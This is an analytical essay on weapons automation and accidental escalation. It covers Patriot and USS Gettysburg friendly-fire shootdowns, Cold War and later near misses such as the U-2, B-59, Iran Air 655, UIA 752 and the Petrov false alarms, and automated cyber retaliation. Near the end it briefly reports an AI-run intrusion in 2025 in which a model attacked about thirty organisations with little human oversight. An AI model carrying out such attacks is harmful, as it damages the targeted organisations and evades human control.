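Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because he includes a case in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. That case shows that pilots had come to see Patriot as a threat, but the battery did not fire, so Hawley's figure is the better measure of mistaken launches.

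The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, nevertheless judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The board found three shortfalls behind the fratricides:

- Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.
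- Patriot, Navy ships and radar aircraft did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, nine missiles arrived over 30 days among some 41,000 coalition sorties.

The third point is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose there are 40,000 friendly flights, and the system mistakes one in 20,000 for a missile and fires on it. Suppose it also engages all nine real missiles. The expected result is

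40,000 × 1/20,000 = 2 friendly aircraft,

and 2 of the 11 engagements hit friends. The system has handled 99.995% of friendly flights correctly. But when it reports a missile, the chance that the report is true is only 9/11, or about 82%. (The error rate is illustrative, chosen to match the outcome.) A crew taught that the system does not confuse aircraft with missiles would act as though that figure were 100%.

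Changing the assumptions one at a time shows what drives the result:

| Friendly flights | Error rate | Real missiles | Friendly aircraft hit | Share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 40,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 40,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 40,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

The 18% therefore depends heavily on how few missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 900, the percentage would have been far lower, even with the same number of friendly crews killed. The last row is the most worrying for a government trying to stay out of a war, because every launch is a mistake when nobody is attacking.

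Errors this rare are also hard to find before a war. If the error rate were one in 20,000, a trial with 10,000 friendly flights would have about a 61% chance of revealing no errors. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below that, testers would need about 60,000 flights without a mistake, and those flights would have to resemble wartime ones. This example also treats errors as random, but real ones cluster under certain conditions. A Tornado descending towards a Patriot battery without working IFF, for instance, was in far more danger than the average flight.

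An independent second check helps a great deal. One that caught nine errors in ten would cut the expected losses from 2 to 0.2. A second radar subject to the same interference, or an operator who accepts whatever the first display shows, would prevent far fewer losses. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing IFF, adding safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control. The first two would reduce false alarms, and the third would help only if operators could recognise those that remained.

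### The Gettysburg and the losses over Kuwait

Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times's account of the Navy's investigation.

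The strike group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that day, and the Houthis had answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The ship took the returning jets for more cruise missiles. Several sources of information that might have corrected the mistake were failing:

- Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening and had performed poorly for weeks.
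- The ship's IFF system had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working.
- The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.
- Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. The ship fired its second missile about a minute after the first, so a prompt order might have spared the second crew. The delay did no further damage, but five minutes is a long time for a ship to remain free to fire while its officers work out whom it is firing at.

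The investigation into the shootdown blamed the commanding officer's decision to fire, which it found wrong on the information available to him and "neither responsible nor prudent", according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It also said that action at multiple levels could have prevented the shootdown. The cruiser had operated with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days and had no part in planning that day's attack. Navy officials said the fault in the identification friend or foe (IFF) software affected ships across the fleet, and that they had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

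The United States lost three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. Early accounts blamed air defences, but later reports attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. If the later reports are right, the case has little to do with automated batteries and is one of many in which a pilot misidentified other aircraft. A wrong first account is an embarrassment between allies, but if the countries were rivals, their leaders could believe it when deciding whether to retaliate.

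### Four explanations for the same accidents

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents holds that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly coupled, that failures will combine in ways nobody can foresee or stop in time. The F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory well. A ghost track, a workaround introduced after the previous accident and an ambiguous order were each survivable alone, but together they led to a pilot's death within seconds. Hawley accepts that both 2003 shootdowns were normal accidents.

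The view that such accidents are inevitable fits the Tornado less well. Tighter classification criteria, Mode 1 codes or a working cockpit warning might each have saved the aircraft, and none of them required anyone to foresee a strange interaction. Because the main causes had known remedies, calling the accident inevitable understates the responsibility of the people in charge of those remedies.

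A rival school studies high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with few accidents because their staff defer to expertise, learn from small failures and stay wary. Hawley, following Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, gives nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers as examples, and says that Patriot units did not meet the standard. The Gettysburg case suggests that these habits do not spread easily. The cruiser had barely trained with the carrier it was escorting, and it fired on the carrier's own jets. Ding adds that researchers mostly studied carriers outside combat, when safety competed with fewer other goals.

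Ding's own explanation starts years earlier, when the military specifies and buys the software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, a contractor fixes the requirements, designs the system, builds it and then tests it. The people who will operate it give feedback near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operator training. Ding also applies the theory to the cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and to a Patriot that failed to stop a Scud at Dhahran in 1991, where 28 American soldiers died. The Patriot's computer had a timing error that grew the longer it ran without a restart. Engineers knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect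 anyone to run the computer for so long.

This account explains better than the others why known faults reached the battlefield, but it offers less evidence that a different method would have prevented them. Ding's positive example is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit whose planning tool helped to manage the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. When the tool had trouble handling the number of flights, engineers fixed it within 12 hours using feedback from its users. But the tool scheduled aircraft during a 17-day operation and did not have to distinguish a Tornado jet from a missile. Ding acknowledges that the consequences of failure were different.

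The last explanation is training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and judged the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a low standard. Hawley quotes both phrases in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) and argues that the crews did what the Army had taught them.

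Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have made much difference, since Patriot's IFF problems left them with little time or information to overrule the system. In the Tornado case, that depends largely on how long the Patriot crew had. If they had one minute, as the Ministry of Defence reported, a sceptical crew could have waited for the flight path to change, or perhaps radioed the neighbouring battery. Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds, in which even an expert could have done little more than accept or reject the symbol on the screen. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. The British board, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder and to American witnesses, found that delay would probably have saved the Tornado. That finding is a good reason to think that training and firing doctrine mattered.

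Patriot's record after 2003 suggests that neither software nor training is enough alone. The Army upgraded the system's software to address many of the faults exposed in Iraq and tested it in 2006. Hawley reports that fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. But the test crews were also poorly trained, so the result does not show how well the new software would have worked with well-trained crews.

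Better training has limits. A supervisor of an automated battery has to stay alert through what one American general called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who spent years trying to improve Patriot training, came to think that it is in many respects unreasonable to ask people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Bode and Watts reach a similar view in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), based on a survey of 28 air defence systems. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, and their roles became "minimal but impossibly complex".

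### Would human approval have stopped the shot?

One way to separate the machine's part from the crew's is to ask whether each accident would still have happened if a person had been required to approve the launch.

| Case | What misled the crew or system | What released the missile | Would required approval have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot phantoms, 1991 | Stray signals classified as missiles | Automatic mode | Perhaps in some cases |
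| Tornado, 2003 | A descending jet classified as an anti-radiation missile | The crew | No, the crew approved it |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A false ballistic missile track | Automatic mode, after the order to "ready" | Possibly |
| Super Hornets, 2024 | Failing IFF and data link, and a false belief that all jets had landed | The captain's decision | No, the captain approved it |

Automatic firing is directly to blame only in the first and third cases. Even in the F/A-18 case the blame is uncertain, because the tactical director, who did not yet intend to fire, believed the missile was real and might have approved the launch a few seconds later. In the Tornado case, automation played a part at an earlier stage, through classification software that the crew had learned to trust. The Gettysburg's captain made a poor decision with failing equipment, and according to later reports, the Kuwaiti case was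 a pilot's error.

Hawley concludes that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is in. The crew that shot down the Tornado supports his conclusion, since its approval added almost nothing to the software's classification of the target. Approval adds more when the person giving it has information that the system lacks, such as which aircraft are due back and by what route. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to the headquarters that might have given them this information, and the Gettysburg's captain believed that all friendly aircraft had already returned.

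## Have local firing decisions and false alarms brought states close to war?

The Patriot and Gettysburg crews shot down American and British aircraft, and neither government had much reason to think this was deliberate. A government whose aircraft are shot down by a rival has more reason to think so, and may already have a plan to retaliate. Since 1962, local commanders in several confrontations have fired, or come close to firing, without a decision by their political leaders, and warning systems have falsely reported nuclear attacks. None of the six episodes below started a war, but the reasons differ, and some had little to do with good judgement by commanders or operators.

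### An unauthorised shot over Cuba

In October 1962 the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft were photographing them. Soviet troops on the island had the S-75, a surface-to-air missile that could reach a U-2. In *Dragon Lady Down* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021), the historian Serhii Plokhy uses Russian documents and Soviet officers' recollections to reconstruct how the troops came to fire it.

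Their orders changed twice in the final day. On the evening of 26 October General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, expected an American attack by morning. He told Moscow that his forces would use all their anti-aircraft weapons if American aircraft struck. At about eight the next morning, with rain setting in and no sign of an attack, he ordered his troops to fire only if the enemy attacked them directly, and not to shoot at American aircraft without an order from him.

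About an hour later, Soviet radar picked up a U-2 flown by Major Rudolf Anderson at more than 20 kilometres. The plane flew over the island for more than an hour without answering radio calls. Regimental commanders pressed their headquarters for permission to shoot, and the duty officer telephoned Pliev's command post near Havana. Pliev had kidney disease and had gone to rest after a sleepless night, and his deputies could not reach him.

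General Stepan Grechko, the deputy in charge of air defence, feared that the photographs would be in Washington within hours. When a radar operator said the aircraft would be gone in five minutes, Grechko decided to shoot it down. "I guess we'll both answer for it," he told another deputy, General Leonid Garbuz, who agreed. A battery in the east of the island fired two missiles and killed Anderson.

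The radar tracked a real aircraft, the officers knew what it was, and the missiles hit it. The escalation was still accidental in SIPRI's terms, because the shot was unauthorised. The radar's main effect was to give the generals a five-minute deadline. They probably did not need to meet it, because Garbuz and Pliev had concluded the evening before that the Americans already knew about many of the missile sites.

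According to HistoryNet, some Soviet commanders thought their orders allowed them to shoot if they sensed an attack coming during an overflight. That may explain why the regiments were so eager, but not why Grechko and Garbuz acted as they did, since both knew of Pliev's prohibition and expected to be held responsible for breaking it.

Moscow had kept tighter control over its nuclear weapons. On the same day, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, "categorically" confirmed by telegram that Pliev could not use them without orders from Moscow (*Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, 1962; the capitalised names are code names). The anti-aircraft missiles seemed a tactical matter, and the only restraint on their use was a local order that two deputies could set aside.

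The minister's report to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, is timed more than 16 hours after the shot. *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (Ivanov and Malinovsky, 1962) gives only one reason for the shot, which was to keep the photographs out of American hands. Later that day Malinovsky told Pliev that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement to avert an attack on Cuba was emerging. The generals in the bunker could judge what the photographs would reveal, but they did not know how close the two governments were to a settlement. By evening they had orders not to use the S-75s at all, and Malinovsky had grounded their fighters to prevent collisions with American reconnaissance planes.

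### Kennedy puts off the planned retaliation

On 23 October President John F. Kennedy had approved a contingency plan for the loss of a U-2, set out in the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962). If hostile action had clearly brought the plane down, his advisers expected to recommend immediate retaliation against the missile site most likely to be responsible. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, could make the decision if Kennedy was unavailable and the evidence of hostile Cuban action was very clear. Eight attack aircraft stood ready to destroy such sites within two hours, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*. If attacks on the flights continued, the committee expected to attack all the surface-to-air missiles in Cuba.

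News of the shootdown reached Kennedy during a meeting on the afternoon of 27 October. Two deputies had decided to fire, against orders, but Kennedy assumed that Moscow had ordered it. He looked for a strategic signal in the shootdown, asking how it fitted with a message he had received from Khrushchev the night before. McNamara did not know. Earlier in the meeting, Llewellyn Thompson, an adviser on the Soviet Union, had warned the committee against drawing conclusions from shots at a reconnaissance plane.

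According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to bomb the site the next day, and McNamara said that an invasion had become almost inevitable. Kennedy kept the reconnaissance flights going without fighter escort and postponed the decision on returning fire until the morning. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that at nine that evening he said that if the planes came under fire again, and once he knew the result of talks at the United Nations, the United States should destroy the missile sites. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, so Kennedy never had to decide whether to attack.

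The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* show generals opposing a small strike, which complicates the common account of a president restraining his generals. When Taylor asked the other chiefs whether to destroy a single missile site, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said no, because they had "little to gain and a lot to lose". General Earle Wheeler of the Army feared that Khrushchev might fire a missile in return. They wanted to bomb Cuba within two days and then invade, but objected to a small strike that would risk retaliation and leave the Soviet missiles in place.

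The plan of 23 October left the last step to a person, who could wait. If the plan had been a standing order to the eight aircraft, they could have destroyed a site, and probably killed its Soviet crew, within two hours of the news.

That night Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) reports him saying that the military wanted to answer fire with fire and that the government would have to do so. The president also secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. An aide recalled that Khrushchev was seriously alarmed to learn that a middle-ranking commander had ordered the shot. Plokhy argues that this loss of control became a key reason Khrushchev accepted the offer. It probably did matter, and it is close to what Schelling meant by a threat that leaves something to chance. But Khrushchev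 also faced American nuclear forces on high alert and had just received a good offer, so nobody can show that he would have refused it if Anderson had not been shot down.

### The nuclear torpedo on submarine B-59

On the same day, American warships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic. It was one of four diesel submarines on their way to Cuba, each carrying a torpedo with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy did not know about the warheads, as Burr and Blanton (2002) explain in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Navy destroyers dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to signal B-59 to surface.

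Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining the signal. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the submarine commanders said in later interviews that they never received it, but Peace News, a British magazine, reports that B-59 did. B-59's batteries were almost flat, and its crew were fainting in temperatures of 45 to 60 degrees Celsius. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow, so he had to work out from the sound of explosions whether a war had begun.

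The witnesses disagree about what he did next:

- **Vadim Orlov**, who led the radio intercept team on board, places the crisis underwater. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes Savitsky losing his temper after an unusually strong explosion and ordering an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and the political officer, and decided to surface.
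- **Ryurik Ketov**, who commanded another of the submarines, places it after B-59 surfaced. American aircraft were flying low over it with searchlights and guns firing. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer was blocking the ladder. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed the captain down. On this account, which the National Security Archive (2022) gives, the order never reached the torpedo officer.
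- **Arkhipov** also describes the danger after surfacing, in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997). He says only that a captain *could* have dived by instinct and assumed that the war had started. He mentions neither an order to use the nuclear torpedo nor his own part in stopping one.

According to Burr and Blanton, the other submarine commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given the order Orlov describes. The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms* reports that the crew never assembled the torpedo. Peace News, drawing on later work by Plokhy, suggests that Savitsky may have called for the torpedo twice, once underwater and once on the surface, which would reconcile most of the testimony. He probably called for it at least once, since several members of his crew recalled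 it, but how close he came to launching it is much less certain. Orlov describes a consultation but no vote, unlike the best-known version, in which Arkhipov averts nuclear war by refusing his consent.

It is also unclear what authority Savitsky had. The captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive. On another submarine, B-130, a special weapons officer told the captain that he could not arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. The written instructions that Arkhipov quotes allowed conventional weapons in response to an armed attack. A captain under such instructions gained the authority to shoot by concluding that he was under attack, as did the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado.

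### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air airliner bound for Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but several crew members remembered an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them and gaining speed. One sailor had picked up a military IFF reply, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport.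 Once someone had called the track an F-14, others fitted what they saw to the attack they expected, which the investigators called "scenario fulfilment".

Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, but the large tactical displays did not show whether it was climbing or descending. To find out, someone had to compare a series of numbers on a smaller screen, in a noisy room during a gun battle. The Navy concluded that the system had worked as designed, but also recommended changes to the display. These findings are consistent because a display can be accurate and still be hard to use under pressure.

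Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He told the regional task force commander that he intended to shoot, and the commander agreed, provided that Rogers first warned the aircraft. But the commander was relying on the cruiser's description of an F-14, so his approval was a weak check on the decision. Most of the warnings went out on a military distress frequency that the airliner could not receive. The captain of the frigate Sides, which was nearby, saw the same track and judged that it was not a threat.

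Rogers had reason to fear waiting. A year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship had not fired in its own defence.

American officials first described the aircraft as an attacking fighter and later corrected themselves. Iran accused the United States of a deliberate crime, took the case to the UN Security Council and sued at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. Investigators have not established that Iran retaliated militarily. About two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think its leaders read the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war in earnest. If so, the mistake helped end the war because Iran believed the attack was deliberate.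 Iran was exhausted after eight years of fighting, and a stronger state might have chosen to fight back.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Its air defence crews then waited for an American response, while Tehran's main airport stayed open. A Ukrainian airliner took off shortly after six in the morning. A Revolutionary Guards crew operating a Tor, a mobile short-range air defence system, fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board.

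The final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, published in March 2021, traced the shootdown to a chain of failures. The crew had moved the unit without realigning it properly, so every direction on its display was wrong by about 105 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The procedures required him to get permission before firing, but he fired without it, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft.

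Canada lost dozens of citizens on the flight and set up its own forensic team, which reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of premeditation. The team held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for leaving the airspace open and failing to control their air defences. It also complained that Iran had produced little evidence for its account of the misalignment. The objection is serious because that account puts most of the blame on one crew, and the armed forces controlled the evidence. A Revolutionary Guards general had also said that the operator had only ten seconds to decide, which is hard to reconcile with the longer sequence in Iran's official report.

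Iran denied the shootdown for three days before admitting it, and protests followed in Iranian cities. In 2023, an Iranian military court sentenced ten people, and Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine sued Iran at the International Court of Justice.

The crisis with the United States was already easing when the cause became known. President Trump had announced new sanctions instead of air strikes on the day of the crash. The air-defense crew had expected American cruise missiles but hit a neutral country's airliner, so the United States, which had forces ready to strike back, had no new reason to use them. If the crew had destroyed an American airliner, the outcome would have been harder to predict.

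### Attacks that existed only on a screen

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed data simulating an attack, usually described as a training tape, into the live warning system. *Machine Failing* adds that a circuit in a ground station failed momentarily at the same time, and treats the alarm as the kind of combination that designers could hardly have predicted. That seems too generous, because designers could have seen that simulated attacks and real warnings should not share a computer without foreseeing the circuit failure. NORAD afterwards built a separate test facility.

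The United States took precautions, though Ding calls them "retaliation measures". About ten fighters took off, missile crews went on higher alert, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later complained in a letter to President Carter. A false alarm can be provocative because the other side may see the forces that respond to it. In June 1980 the warning system produced further false alarms, which engineers traced to a faulty chip.

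The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a new satellite warning system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Analysts later attributed the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle.

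In later interviews, Petrov said he doubted the alarm because a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and he did not fully trust the new system. He also admitted to a gut feeling. The account comes largely from his own recollections and those of a retired general, since Moscow has published no investigation. Petrov did not control any missiles. If he had reported an attack, officers above him would still have had to believe it, and Soviet leaders would have had to order a response.

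His first reason was sound, and a calculation shows why. Suppose that the chance of an American attack on a given day was one in 100,000, that only one attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, and that the satellites produced a false alarm of this kind once in 1,000 days. (These numbers are illustrative.) When five missiles appear, the chance that the attack is real is

(0.00001 × 0.01) / (0.00001 × 0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 0.0001,

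or about one in 10,000. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be one in 100, the same display would mean a chance of about 9%. An officer who dismissed it in the first case might reasonably hesitate in the second.

The same reasoning would have failed in 1979, when the screens showed an attack as large as a real first strike would have been. A second set of sensors, which did not share the fault, exposed the false alarm.

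### Were people the safeguard?

The examples of Petrov and Arkhipov, which writers often cite to show that a person must stay in the loop, support a narrower claim. People also gave the orders that killed Anderson and the passengers of both airliners, and in two of those three shootdowns they broke the rules to do so. One way to separate the two kinds of case is to ask what a machine would have done if it had strictly followed the orders in force, using the information available.

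| Case | Source of the error | What limited escalation | What a strictly obedient machine would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, 1962 | Two deputies set aside their orders | Kennedy's delay and a negotiated deal | Held fire |
| B-59, 1962 | Signals that resembled an attack | Probably Arkhipov | Depends on whether it classed the signals as an attack |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A crew misread accurate data | Iran's weakness, then diplomacy | Perhaps held fire |
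| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | A misaligned radar and an unauthorised shot | A crisis that was already easing | Held fire, since no permission came |
| NORAD, 1979 | Simulated data in a live system | Checks against other sensors | Reported an attack |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Misread sunlight | Petrov's scepticism | Reported an attack |

A machine that always follows its rules does better than people when they break a sound rule, but worse when the rule is sound and the information is false. In the last two cases, the machine would only have passed on a false report, unless leaders had also delegated the nuclear response in advance.

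This comparison makes an automated battery look slightly better than it should. Someone has to enter its orders, and Pliev changed his twice in a day. A battery still set to his order of 26 October would have had to classify a U-2 carrying a camera as either part of an American strike or not. If Grechko's own officers could open the lock that prevented firing, he might also have overridden it.

Bode and Watts argue that operators need to understand how a system works and where it is weak, understand the wider situation, and be able to question the system's output. These conditions are a better test than whether a human was present. Petrov largely met all three. The crew of the Vincennes had accurate data but misunderstood the situation, while the Tor operator apparently did not know that his display was wrong. Grechko understood his equipment but lacked the one political fact that mattered,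 so meeting these conditions must require knowledge that no weapon display provides.

No weapon in the six cases fired without a person's order, so they are poor evidence about automatic mode. The Patriot launches of 1991 and 2003 are more informative about that. The six cases are better evidence about the value of time and about warning and identification equipment, which can give several levels of command the same false picture. Kennedy had a night to wait, while Rogers had under four minutes.

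### The wars that lists of near misses leave out

A list of near misses excludes false alarms and local clashes that contributed to a war. These usually appear in histories of that war instead.

The Gulf of Tonkin incident is the clearest example of a false alarm that helped lead to war. On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers off North Vietnam reported that torpedo boats were attacking them. Boats had attacked one of the destroyers two days earlier, but this time the evidence came mainly from radar and sonar. The commander at the scene soon sent a message doubting many of the reports, which he blamed on freak weather and overeager sonar operators. People had hours to question the sensor reports, but President Lyndon Johnson still ordered air strikes. Three days later Congress passed the resolution that he used to expand the war. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security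 Agency, later concluded from intercepted communications that no attack had taken place on 4 August. Johnson's officials were already considering a wider war, so the false alarm was more an occasion for expanding it than a cause.

In July 1937 a clash between Japanese and Chinese troops near the Marco Polo Bridge, outside Beijing, grew within weeks into a full-scale war. Local commanders negotiated truces while both governments sent reinforcements. Human judgement looks less reliable in a list of cases that includes this one and the Gulf of Tonkin than in a list built around Petrov.

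Most wrongful shootdowns have not led to war, which is real evidence that governments can absorb them. The number of cases is small, however. Take seven well-known losses of airliners to military fire, in 1973, 1983, 1988, 2001, 2014, 2020 and 2024. None started a war between the states concerned. If each had carried a 35% chance of doing so, the probability of seven without a war would be

0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05.

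The record alone therefore cannot rule out risks well above one in ten. The true figure is probably far lower, because the victims' governments often had little wish or ability to fight, but that is a judgement about politics rather than a result of counting cases. It is also less reassuring about a shootdown between two nuclear powers during a crisis.

The selection effect is more severe for nuclear false alarms. Suppose there have been ten serious alarms, that people catch each one with probability *q*, and that a missed alarm destroys the society that would have recorded it. Any surviving historians will find ten successes whether *q* is 0.99 or 0.5. There would be survivors in about nine in ten histories if *q* were 0.99, but in only about one in 1,000 if it were 0.5, so survival looks like strong evidence for the higher figure. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow*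 (2010) that observers cannot use their own survival as evidence so simply, though the philosopher Teruji Thomas has since disputed their reasoning. The problem matters less for limited wars, because many people would survive to record them.

Good decisions to hold fire are also missing from the record, because nobody ordinarily investigates a crew that looks at an ambiguous track for three minutes and lets it pass. The captain of the Sides judged Iran Air 655 correctly, but historians know this only because another ship shot the plane down.

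## Can an automated cyber response start or widen a conflict?

The Tor crew that shot down the Ukrainian airliner misidentified its target but hit the object it aimed at. Software that automatically strikes back over a computer network may instead hit a machine whose owner had no part in the attack, in a country outside the dispute. It may do so within seconds, possibly without anyone outside the agency that runs it knowing. But governments have tolerated a lot of hacking without going to war over it, so a mistaken cyber response may be less dangerous than a mistaken missile launch.

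### From blocking an intruder to striking back

Suppose a power company discovers an intruder in its network. The company, or a government agency acting for it, has five main responses:

| Response | Where it takes effect | What a mistake may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block the traffic | The defender's network | A legitimate user loses a connection |
| Isolate infected machines | The defender's network | The company loses a service for a few hours |
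| Trace the source | The defender's own records, then possibly other people's computers | The defender suspects, or breaks into, the wrong computer |
| Disable a server in a third country | A bystander's network | An innocent owner loses the server |
| Disrupt the attacker's own systems | An opponent's network | The defender attacks a state that was not responsible |

Ordinary security software already blocks connections and isolates machines without human approval, because mistakes are usually minor and easy to undo. There are exceptions, such as cutting off a control room at the wrong moment.

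A defender can begin tracing a cyberattack without entering anyone else's machines, by reading its own logs or asking an internet provider for records. It goes outside its own network when it breaks into the computer that sent the traffic to see who controls it. If that computer is abroad, the break-in can become an act against another state. Governments disagree about whether merely entering a foreign computer breaks international law, but disabling one is much harder to present as defence. Whether a machine counts as part of the defender's network depends more on who controls it than on where it is. For example, a power company's network includes a server it rents in a foreign data centre, but not one in the hospital across the street.

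The case for automating cyber responses is that attackers have become very fast. In the AI-run intrusion disclosed in November 2025, the model attacked about thirty organisations and people stepped in at only a handful of points, according to the Modern War Institute. A defender who stops to deliberate before blocking such an attack will probably lose. But this mainly supports automating responses inside the defender's own network. An air defence battery has to destroy a missile to stop it, whereas a network defender can often stop an intrusion by cutting a connection. After that, acting against the server at the other end is seldom urgent.

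A response outside one's own network is sometimes urgent. A flood of traffic may be too large to filter, or one server may be controlling malicious software inside thousands of other networks whose owners nobody can warn in time. Disabling that server quickly could protect many people, which is the best argument for automating such a response.

### Why it is hard to automate a response abroad

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack. Software can often identify within seconds which machine sent the malicious traffic. Finding out who was controlling that machine, and for which government if any, can take intelligence agencies weeks. An article in War on the Rocks notes that identifying an attacker quickly and confidently enough to support retaliation is difficult.

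Attackers often pass their traffic through several hijacked computers in different countries. If investigators have a 90% chance of correctly tracing each link in a chain of four, they reach the right machine only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Some attackers also plant false evidence. The malicious software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code resembling that of North Korean hackers, and some analysts initially blamed North Korea. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Two detection tools that rely on the same planted evidence will give the same result, much as the two Patriot batteries both detected a missile that did not exist.

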